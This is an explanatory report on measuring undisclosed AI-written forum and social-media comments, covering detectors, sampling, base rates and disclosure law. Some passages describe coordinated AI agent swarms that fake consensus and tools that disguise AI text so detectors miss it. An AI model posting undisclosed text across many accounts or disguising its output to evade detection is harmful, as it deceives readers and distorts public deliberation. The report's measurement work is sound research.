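# Measuring undisclosed AI-written participation in online discussion and its effect on deliberation

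## What undisclosed AI-written participation is, and what public discussion needs

Undisclosed AI-written participation means posting text written by a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) in a public discussion without telling readers. It happens in forums, in comment sections and on social media. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in Schneier on Security, adds newspapers' letters pages and the mail that lawmakers get from constituents. Researchers want to know how common the practice is and how it affects those discussions. Both are hard to establish because posters seldom say so when they use AI, and the text often looks ordinary.

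### One thread and what can lie behind a comment

In 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued about whether people should run their comments through a language model. A user named usefulposter had posted the site's rule in a thread titled *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, which had 1,582 comments a day later. One commenter, planb, who is not a native English speaker, wrote a paragraph about using models to find better phrasing and put ChatGPT's rewording of it underneath.

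Other users discussed the differences between the two versions. planb had written that a model's verbatim output "always" sounds blunt, and ChatGPT had changed this to "often". Planktonne found the new version flatter and slightly different in meaning, while pegasus found it clearer and more precise. Someone explained that the original word "search" had suggested listing candidate phrases and throwing most of them out. planb agreed that this was the intended meaning and that the rewording had lost some of it. One reader wished that planb had swapped the labels on the two paragraphs to see whether anybody would notice. Another accused Planktonne, who had criticized machine prose, of using AI.

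Here everyone could see both texts and knew where each came from, but readers usually see only one text, which could have been written in several ways.

A person may paste a model's reply into a discussion. Some posters disclose this by opening with "I asked Gemini". Such comments were common enough that a user asked, in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*, whether the site should ban them. Without that opening, the same comment passes as the poster's own writing.

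A person may also write a draft and have a model reword it. This category has no clear boundary. Hacker News's moderator, who posts as dang, looked into comments that seemed machine-made and found that most of the users had run their text through a tool such as a grammar checker. They did not think of this as AI editing, but it left traces of a model in the text.

One operator may run many accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that coordinate, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, treats a hybrid as the most likely near-term form, in which machines supply volume and people supply local knowledge and judgement. Both papers are mainly about an expected danger, so neither is evidence of how many such networks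 exist.

Finally, an agent may post by itself. An agent here is a program that has a goal and an account, chooses which threads to join, and writes the replies. The person who set it up may never read what it posts.

Arguments about "AI comments" tend to conflate three questions: who chose the view, who wrote the words, and whether anyone told the readers. In planb's case, a person chose the view, ChatGPT wrote the second version, and the readers knew. If someone asks a model what to think of a zoning plan and then rewrites its argument in their own words, the view came from the model, and no study of the wording will reveal that. A campaign operator with two hundred accounts chooses the view, has a model write the words, and hides both facts. An AI agent loosely instructed to join discussions about energy may choose the view as well as the words.

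The terms used for measurement depend only on how a text was worded, regardless of who posts it. AI-written text is text whose wording comes wholly or mostly from a large language model. AI-edited text is text that a person drafted and a language model then reworded. Either kind is undisclosed if it appears without a notice that would tell an ordinary reader that a model wrote or reworded it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply a similar test to legal notices and reject those that appear only in the terms of use or under layers of menus. A notice on an account's profile page seems to fail for the same reason, since a reader can read a whole thread without opening the profile.

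### What deliberation needs

Deliberation is public discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds because of them. It is possible despite poor spelling and rudeness, but it is harder without independent participants, accurate signs of how many people hold a view, or people who take responsibility for the reasons they give.

Independence matters because agreement is good evidence only when people reach it separately. If seven out of ten people reach the same answer on their own, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. It is much weaker evidence if all seven asked the same model, even if each of them posts in good faith. This risk is clearest when people paste a model's replies, and milder when they use a model to reword their own. One defender of rewording in planb's thread conceded that a single edited comment reads fine, but thirty in a row sound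 as if one person had written them all. Comments can share a style without sharing an opinion, but a model that softens "always" to "often" may do so for many writers, which would make the discussion as a whole more hedged than the people in it.

Readers also roughly judge how popular a view is by counting the names and comments behind it. An operator with many accounts distorts that count even if every argument posted is a good one. In Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders draw the line at lobbyists who write many letters and pass them off as individual opinions, an old practice that AI makes cheaper. One person who pastes or rewords one AI-written comment does not distort the count. Independent agents are harder to classify, because a thousand of them with unrelated owners could distort the apparent balance of opinion as badly as a coordinated campaign, without anyone having planned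 it.

Public discussion also needs answerability, because a reason invites follow-up questions and somebody has to be there to defend it or give it up. Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about language models, has a personal rule that he writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I" himself. He lets models write software documentation, but he edits out sentences about why he designed something as he did, because the model made that rationale up. A person who pastes in a model's reply may likewise be giving a reason they never had and cannot defend. An agent can respond to follow-up questions indefinitely, but nobody holds the view or loses face if it turns out wrong. Using a model to reword one's own comment does little damage to answerability so long as the writer checks the result.

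Designers of formal deliberation have tried to build in such conditions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) sets requirements for discussions in which AI helps hundreds or thousands of participants arrive at joint statements. Its requirements include a record linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, a right for participants to challenge how the system represents them, and human ratification with a veto. An open comment thread has none of these safeguards, and a reader who does not know that a model took part has no reason to ask for them.

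### The case for AI help

Schneier and Sanders also make the best-known argument in favor of AI writing help. In Schneier on Security, they argue that the rich and powerful have always been able to hire people to turn their ideas into persuasive prose, and they welcome a technology that offers the same help to everyone else, including authors whose first language is not English. *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a post on LessWrong, adds that rules against AI text are often based on the assumption that people take ideas from a model and rephrase them, when many second-language writers produce the ideas and the draft themselves and use the model for grammar. A neurodivergent user in planb's thread explained that being understood sometimes mattered more than sounding like oneself.

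The comment *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* goes further and calls it a fallacy to dismiss an argument because of its source. This is correct for arguments, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who typed it. But comments can also be testimony ("I took this drug for two years and it helped") or add to a head count ("I agree with the last speaker"), and these are worthless unless a real person had the experience or holds the view. The case for AI help is therefore strong for rewording and weaker for pasted replies, and it does not justify one person running two hundred accounts.

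Not all second-language writers want help from AI. One told planb that they never used it because the "taste" of their thoughts got lost completely. The moderator dang also thinks readers are better off with people's own imperfect English, but grants that a nervous newcomer could not know this.

People could use a model to reword a comment and disclose it, but those who admit it or are found out risk being attacked. For example, dang has seen many users attacked for running a comment through ChatGPT to fix the grammar. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026), by a researcher of online communities who moderates Reddit's AskHistorians forum, reports that accusations of AI use are often made against English learners and disabled people, and that the accused are often real people with expertise. The people who would gain most from a model's help therefore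 have good reason not to disclose it. Some undisclosed AI-written text must come from people who are not trying to deceive anyone about what they think, so the amount of such text does not measure manipulation.

### What disclosure law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines count social-media bots and agents among such systems. This duty does not cover AI output that a person passes on. Organisations and professionals who use AI to write published text informing the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt. Providers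 must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, and since 2 December 2026 this duty has covered systems that were already on the market. California's law is narrower, and has been operative since July 2019 according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only where the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* limits "bot" to automated accounts whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a bill to extend the duty to every bot, whatever its purpose. The bill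 passed the Assembly but stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). Neither the EU nor the California law requires a private person to tell readers that ChatGPT wrote or reworded a forum comment they post.

### Why rare AI text produces many false alarms

Because so little of this text is labeled, researchers have to infer its prevalence, the share of a defined set of posts, comments, accounts or views that is AI-written. Many start with a detector, a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given text. They then flag as AI-written every text that scores above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but also lowers sensitivity. If some human-written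 texts score higher than some AI-written ones, no threshold can eliminate both kinds of error.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) works through an example with 10,000 texts, 1% of them AI-written, and an imaginary detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human-written | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
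| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, about 16%. The detector wrongly flags just one human text in twenty, but there are 99 human texts for every AI-written one, so false flags outnumber correct ones. Anyone who took the flagged share as the prevalence would report 5.9% instead of 1%. If half the texts were AI-written, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. The flagged share would then match the true prevalence, but only because the detector would miss 250 AI-written texts, the same number as its false flags.

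In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

For Schnell's detector this falls to one half when prevalence is 5%, and below that level most flags are wrong.

Detector studies often report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random AI-written text above a random human one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to whether a particular flag is right. If the scores for human and AI text follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with the error rates in the table has an AUROC of about 0.99, even though 84% of its flags in the table's example are false. With a stricter threshold that flags only 0.5% of human texts, the same detector would catch about 76 of the 100 AI-written texts and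 raise about 50 false alarms. Roughly six flags in ten would then be right, but the detector would miss about a quarter of the AI-written texts.

A detector that displays "98% AI-generated" has the same problem. Schnell points out that the number may be a rescaled score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made, and that reading it as a probability requires an assumption about how common AI-generated text is where the text came from. This differs a good deal between sites. Gilbert quotes an estimate that around 5% of Reddit is AI-generated, and perhaps as much as 40% of LinkedIn. If those figures were right, and the detector's error rates held on both sites, about half of its flags would be correct on Reddit and about 93% on LinkedIn.

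## Choosing what to count and drawing the sample

Gilbert's figures for Reddit and LinkedIn are close to those published in July 2026 by Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. Any such percentage depends on what the researchers chose to count. They may count posts or comments, texts or accounts, everything on a site or only what people saw there, and they may include or exclude AI-edited text. In Pangram's data, the rate for Reddit is 2% for replies and 12% for posts that start threads.

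### Pangram's browsing data

Pangram's Chrome extension labels posts as human-written or AI-generated while the user scrolls. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, Pangram's chief executive, Spero (2026), reported results from users who agreed to share them. The results covered 1,002,627 items on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit, from the extension's launch on 24 April to the end of June. Pangram counted each item once and left out anything under 50 words. The detector flagged 13.8% of the items.

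The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives Pangram's breakdown of the share flagged as fully AI-generated:

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Long items had higher rates everywhere except on Substack. Across the five platforms, the detector flagged about 26% of items over 250 words.

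LinkedIn supplied a third of the items and 62% of the flags. Given the overall rate of 13.8%, this means the detector flagged about 26% of LinkedIn items. Both LinkedIn figures in the table are higher than that, and an average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so the figures can't all measure the same thing. Some may include comments or partly AI-written text that others leave out.

### Posts, comments and accounts

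On Reddit, the detector flagged 4.4% of all items but 11.6% of top-level posts, the ones that start a thread. It classed all but 1.9% of replies as human-written, and replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, so they pulled the average down. Length explains little of the gap. Top-level posts were about six times as likely as replies to be AI-generated, and 5.25 times as likely after Spero controlled for length. On LinkedIn, posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, but comments were slightly more likely after controlling for length.

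The figure for replies matters more for research on deliberation, because people mostly answer each other's reasons in replies. But top-level posts set the topic and usually have more readers than any single reply. Reporting the two figures separately is better than giving only the combined 4.4%, which would change if people replied more, even if nobody changed how they used AI.

Counting accounts can give a different result from counting comments. If 1,000 people on a forum write five comments each and ten automated accounts write 500 each, half of the comments are AI-written, but about 1% of the accounts are automated. The share of comments describes what readers scroll through, while the share of accounts is closer to a count of participants.

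Some studies start from a list of accounts and then collect their posts. PPC Land describes one by Originality.ai, another detection company, which collected 3,368 long LinkedIn posts from 99 influential profiles and classed 53.7% as likely AI. The average was 34 posts per profile, so a few prolific profiles could change the result a lot. The sample also covers only influential people, who may use AI more or less than other LinkedIn users.

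### Fully AI-written or also AI-edited

Pangram flagged 23.9% of articles on X as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as AI-assisted or mixed. A researcher could therefore report 24% or 47% from the same scan, depending on whether they count the second group. LinkedIn had the highest rate of fully AI-generated long text, but X articles had the highest rate when Spero included mixed text.

The boundary between these categories is partly Pangram's choice. Its detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) classifies scores up to 0.25 as human, scores above that and up to 0.75 as lightly or moderately AI-assisted, and higher scores as AI. A middle score does not show whether a person wrote the draft, so "AI-assisted" only roughly matches AI-edited text. The score also does not account for disclosure, so these figures can include comments that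 open with "I asked Gemini".

### Published texts and texts that people saw

Chavda (2026) reports in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, that one in ten of 10,000 webpages sampled at random in July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The lower figure includes many pages too old to have been written by a chatbot. Similarly, the share of AI text in a forum's whole archive will be far lower than the share in last month's comments.

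Studies of published text include pages that hardly anybody reads. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026) found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites, but these could mostly be spam sites that nobody visits. 404 Media argues in *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that Pangram's data is more useful because it covers what people encounter.

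This is only partly right, because Pangram counted each item once. Its figure is the AI-written share of the distinct items that at least one participant saw, which can differ from the AI-written share of views. Suppose participants see 100 posts, ten of them AI-written. If ten participants see each human post and only one sees each AI post, AI text makes up 10% of the items but about 1% of the views. Attention can be very uneven in practice. GPTZero, which also sells a detector, sampled posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and classed only eight as human-written. Those eight drew about 42% of all comments.

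Browsing data also depends on which sites the users visit. In *Scrolling through ghosts*, Cui (2026) analysed 43 million distinct posts that users of GPTZero's extension had seen. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the flagged share rose from about 10% early in the year to 19% in July. But the 10% figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the 19% figure also covers Facebook and YouTube. Facebook's rate was 25%, so adding it could have raised the average without any change in behaviour. Some of the growth was probably real, since Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports a rise from about 30% in March to 42% in July for LinkedIn alone. A counter on GPTZero's website carries the headline "14.4% of the internet is AI", but that percentage refers only to 2.98 million texts that the company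 scanned.

### Is Pangram's figure a lower bound?

Spero told 404 Media that the problem is probably worse than his data suggests. He reasons that people who install a detector care more about AI text than most, and so are more likely to block or mute those who post it. An interview in Ochuko's *the internet is full of people who never say anything* gives the example of a member of Pangram's team who unfollowed several big accounts because they posted so much AI content.

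The same interview gives a reason to doubt that the figure is a lower bound. The team built the extension after noticing more and more AI text in their own feeds. If other users installed it for the same reason, they may have seen more AI text than the average person. Without LinkedIn, the flagged share falls to about 8% by Spero's totals, so people who don't use LinkedIn probably see less AI text than the headline figure suggests. Including short posts, which are missing from the data, might also lower the average, while counting AI text that the detector missed would raise it. Calling the figure a lower bound is therefore a guess about which of these errors is largest, and it can't be tested with data from volunteers alone.

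Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result, because a high figure advertises its product. The homepage for Pangram's *AI Detector* lists Substack as a customer, and Substack had the lowest rate for long posts. Nothing indicates that this affected the numbers, but one company built the detector, recruited the users and wrote the analysis. 404 Media disclosed that Pangram had once advertised with it. GPTZero found a similar rate for LinkedIn, but this is only limited reassurance because its data also comes from people who chose to install a detector.

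An academic team could recruit participants instead. Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector* is an extension that only invited, consenting participants may use, on X and LinkedIn. Recruitment helps if the people who accept resemble ordinary users of the two sites. The extension uses Pangram's detector, so it would make the same errors. It also labels each post participants see, which could change what they read and whom they follow during the study.

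### What a minimum length leaves out

Detectors look for patterns, and a short comment contains few of them. Pangram (2025) gives this reason for its 50-word minimum, using the word "delve" as an example. In its data, "delve" appears nearly 15 times as often in AI text as in human text, but a single use doesn't prove that AI wrote a comment, because people use the word too. The right minimum depends on the detector. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors and found that Pangram lost little of its accuracy below 50 words, while the performance of the others varied from case to case.

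A study that leaves out short comments has no evidence about them, and the rate among longer comments is a poor substitute because rates change with length. *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on GPTZero's data, gives a flagged share of 5% for posts under 300 characters, 38% for those between 1,000 and 2,000, and 26% for those over 5,000. The low rate for short posts could mean that people write them themselves, or that the detector misses more AI text when it has less text to analyze.

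Excluding short comments can make the measured share of AI-written comments very different from the share for the whole forum. Suppose 60% of a forum's comments are under 50 words and are excluded, and 2% of the rest are AI-written. The share for the whole forum could be anywhere from 0.8%, if none of the short comments are AI-written, to 60.8%, if all of them are. Both extremes are implausible, but the data does not rule out either. The estimate would also miss a campaign made up of comments like "I agree, this worked for me too."

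### Drawing from an archive

Outside researchers rarely know what people viewed, so most have to sample published text. For Reddit, they can use Arctic Shift, an archive that lets anyone download a community's posts and comments. Hacker News has a searchable archive run by Algolia. Each query returns a limited number of results, so researchers have to search one short period at a time and then sample at random from everything they collected. Taking the top results for a keyword would favour popular comments and certain topics.

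Moderators and users may remove AI-written comments more often than others. Suppose people post 1,000 comments, 60 of them AI-written, and moderators remove 40 of the AI-written ones and 20 others. AI text makes up 6% of what people posted but only 2.1% of what is still visible. An archive that copied each comment soon after it appeared may still have the missing text. An archive made months later will have only a placeholder such as "[removed]", which a minimum-length rule then discards as though it were a short comment. Platforms also block some comments before they appear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn blocked billions of automated attempts to comment within a few months.

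Researchers who sample several communities also have to decide how to combine them. If 2% of 90,000 comments in one community are AI-written, and 20% of 10,000 in another, the share of all comments is 3.8%. Giving each community equal weight yields 11%, which measures how common AI text is in a typical community but lets a tiny, spam-filled community count as much as a huge one.

A study also needs a baseline of text posted in the same forum before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Almost any flag on such text is a false alarm. General error rates can't replace this baseline, because those that Masrour and colleagues list cover news, recipes, Amazon reviews and other texts, but not forum comments. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a similar check, in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan African Review had published before 2024.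 With only 150 texts, the false positive rate could still be about 2%. Whitcomb also discusses the worry that the detector may have been trained on old articles, which would make it look more accurate than it is on new text.

### A sampling plan for one forum

Take a forum that receives 4,000 top-level posts and 40,000 comments between 1 September and 29 November. A researcher wants to know how much of this is AI-written and has a detector with a 50-word minimum. A possible plan is:

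| | Published | At least 50 words | Sample | Baseline sample, same dates in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level posts | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Comments | 40,000 | 16,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The researcher copies new items every ten minutes and checks a week later which have disappeared. The researcher can then report the AI-written share of all copied items and of those that stayed up. Items that disappear before the first copy are counted separately, with no estimate of how many were AI-written.

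Posts and comments need separate random samples because posts are much rarer. If 12% of posts are AI-written, the estimate from a sample of 1,500 will usually be within 1.6 percentage points of that figure. If 2% of comments are AI-written, the estimate from a sample of 3,000 will usually be within half a percentage point. These margins cover only sampling error, not the detector's mistakes. The researcher should sample individual comments rather than whole threads. A hundred threads with 30 comments each would also give 3,000 comments, but the estimate would be less precise because comments in the same thread tend to resemble each other.

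To get one figure for the forum, the researcher has to weight each sample by the number of items it represents. With rates of 12% for 3,000 posts and 2% for 16,000 comments, the weighted figure is 3.6%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 5.3%, because the plan deliberately samples posts at a higher rate than comments. Neither figure covers the 24,000 short comments or the 1,000 short posts.

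The baseline is 3,000 old comments, chosen by the same length rule and from the same season as the main sample. If the detector flags none of them, its false positive rate on such comments is probably below 0.1%. That is small compared with a prevalence of 2%, but a rate of 1% would not be.

A claim about accounts would need a separate sample of, say, 500 of the accounts that posted in the period, because a random sample of comments over-represents accounts that post often. The detector doesn't identify disclosed AI use, so someone has to read the flagged items and set aside those whose authors said they had used AI.

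## Scoring single posts and comments with detectors

Once researchers have drawn a sample, they can run a detector on each post or comment in it. Most detectors are either zero-shot detectors or trained classifiers. Zero-shot detectors use existing language models to measure how predictable a text is, and they need no labelled examples. Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and AI text from many labelled examples of both.

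### Zero-shot detectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the word after "President" is "Joe" with a probability of 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unexpected tokens have high surprisal. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo. The AI essays had lower surprisal on average, and their surprisal varied less within each essay.

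Average surprisal alone is a poor guide, because it depends on the subject as well as the writer. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had higher average surprisal than typical human text, because those words rarely occur together and the detector did not have the prompt that explained them. Two widely used detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, deal with this by comparing the actual words with what a model would predict at the same points.

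Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, define a score that they call conditional probability curvature:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here x is the text, and log p(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities that one language model, the scoring model, assigns to its tokens. A sampling model, which can be the same model, generates alternative tokens for each position, given the original preceding text. The scoring model also assigns log-probabilities to these alternatives. The totals for many sets of alternatives (10,000 by default) have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score d is the number of standard deviations by which the actual text is more predictable than the average set of alternatives. It was usually near 0 for human text and near 3 for machine text.

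Suppose a model offers three tokens at every position, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A text that always uses the most likely token has a d of about 3.1 if it is 20 tokens long, but only about 1.5 if it is five tokens long. The gap between the text and the alternatives grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. Short AI-written comments therefore score closer to human text than long ones do.

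In tests by Bao and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT caught about 80% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging 1% of human-written ones. It was about 340 times faster than its predecessor, DetectGPT, which makes it practical for scoring millions of comments.

Binoculars divides one average surprisal by another:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

L is the number of tokens in the text, xᵢ is the token at position i, and v ranges over every token that could appear there. p and q are the probabilities that two closely related models assign to a token, given the preceding text. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B-Instruct for p and Falcon-7B for q. The numerator is the average surprisal of the actual tokens. The denominator is the average surprisal that the first model assigns to the second model's predictions. An unusual subject raises both, so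 the ratio changes much less than the numerator does.

Human text has an average B of about 1, and Binoculars flags texts below 0.901. It correctly flagged the capybara text, which scored 0.73. But the US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell below the threshold. These texts appear so often in training data that models predict them easily. For the same reason, Binoculars could wrongly flag a comment that quotes a law or a well-known speech at length.

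Both detectors can use different pairs of models. *SPADE* (2026) runs each detector with three pairs, from the Falcon, LLaMA and Qwen families. Changing the pair changes the scores, so a study that reports only "Fast-DetectGPT" and a threshold omits the model pair, which other researchers need to repeat it.

A simpler zero-shot method is to ask a language model whether a human or an AI wrote the text. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors on social media posts about disasters, does this by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the answers "human" and "AI".

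### Trained classifiers

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram built its first detector. Pangram began with a pool of about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. A language model then wrote "synthetic mirrors" of texts from this pool, each on the same subject as the original, for instance by making up a title for an essay and writing a new essay under that title. Because the two texts share a subject, the classifier cannot succeed just by learning which subjects are common in AI text. After a first round of training, Pangram ran the classifier on more human texts, added those it wrongly flagged and their mirrors to the training data, and trained it again.

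Accuracy depends a lot on whether the training data resembles the text under study. When Emi and Spero left all email out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails from the company Enron that US authorities had made public. After they added most of the Enron emails to the training data, it made no errors on 1,000 held-back emails. Thorat (2026) says in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* that trained classifiers in general do well on text like their training data and worse on other text.

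Pangram's first detector classified texts as human or AI. EditLens, an open model from Pangram and two universities, estimates how much a model changed a text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) started with human-written reviews, stories from Reddit, educational webpages and news articles. Language models wrote a new text to match each original and edited the originals according to 303 instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive".

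Thai and colleagues measured how far each edited version had moved from the original. One measure is the distance between lists of numbers that represent the two texts' meanings. Another counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in the original. They then trained EditLens to predict the amount of change from the edited version alone, because researchers who find a comment online do not have the original. The score estimates how heavily a model edited the text and is not a probability.

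EditLens correctly sorted 90% of its test texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The figure was 75% for GPTZero, 73% for the Pangram detector of the time, 61% for Fast-DetectGPT and 49% for Binoculars. This comparison favours EditLens, because its developers made the test texts in the same way as its training texts. Its F1 score, which combines missed texts and false flags on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails and to 0.85 on text from a model whose output was not in its training data.

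Pangram's commercial detector has used EditLens technology since version 3.0, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026). The cut-offs between categories vary by version. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counts EditLens scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, while Pangram 3.3 uses 0.75. Researchers therefore need to report the version and its cut-offs with their results.

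### Error rates in recent tests

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human text. Pangram reports that its detector has a false positive rate of 0.0041%, misses 0.34% of AI texts, and has an AUROC of 0.9916 (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*). These figures cannot all come from the same texts, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.9966. The AUROC probably comes from a harder test.

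Outside researchers have also found very few false positives from Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 webpages from a control period, in which almost any flag would be a false alarm. Pangram flagged two pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593, or 8%.

Missed AI text is a bigger problem than human text wrongly flagged as AI. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the detector Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers and several thousand that models had rewritten. Pangram wrongly flagged only one human abstract, but it missed 27% of the rewritten ones in the social sciences and 45% in the health sciences. The share it missed depended strongly on which version of a language model rewrote the abstracts. Prevalence measured with such a detector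 could therefore fall when people switch to a new model, even if they use AI just as much.

That test counted an AI text as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors, it also counted a "mixed" verdict on AI text as a miss. The same detector can therefore have quite different sensitivities on the same texts, depending on the rule.

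Evidence on short, informal text is thinner. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, including Reddit posts, and neither detector made a mistake. With only 200 texts of each kind, the false positive or false negative rate could still be about 1.5%. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on scientific writing and found that text length affected Pangram 4's sensitivity much more than that of the paper's own detectors. Jabarian and Imas had found that an earlier version of Pangram lost little accuracy on texts under 50 words. Neither result establishes how well Pangram 4 detects a 30-word AI-written reply in a forum.

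AI-edited text gives very different results depending on the detector. *SnapJudge* includes tests on text that models had polished or rewritten, in which three open detectors flagged these shares:

| Type of editing | EditLens | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor polish | 13% | 1% | 6% |
| Major polish | 65% | 1% | 18% |
| Rewrite (from a different set of texts) | 76% | 0.2% | 1% |

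If people on a forum drafted their own comments and then polished them with ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT could classify almost all of the comments as human-written, while EditLens would flag many of them. Fast-DetectGPT's low figures are an advantage in a study of strictly AI-written text, but a serious gap in one that also counts AI-edited text.

Commercial detectors can flag many texts that have been only lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38%. The paper treats these as false positives because people wrote the originals, but they are errors only if the aim is to count AI-written text alone.

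Rewording AI-written text makes detectors less likely to catch it. In a test by Thai and colleagues, the EditLens score of AI text fell in 89% of cases after people edited it. Tools that disguise AI text have a larger effect. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been run through such tools. A low share of flagged posts is therefore weak evidence that a forum is free of organised campaigns, because their operators have the most reason to avoid detection.

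### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias against non-native writers is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. As Schnell recounts, they ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which makes their text more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to 12%, even though the essays now contained AI-written wording.

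Newer detectors do much better on essays. Binoculars classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners correctly, and correcting the essays' grammar did not change the result. Emi and Spero report no false positives for Pangram on the 91 TOEFL essays and a false positive rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by students in Asia. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.3 has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions, so those versions must have made some of these errors.

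The strongest independent evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a study of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT. Its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English test, than for others. False positives are therefore unlikely to explain why it flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones in 2025.

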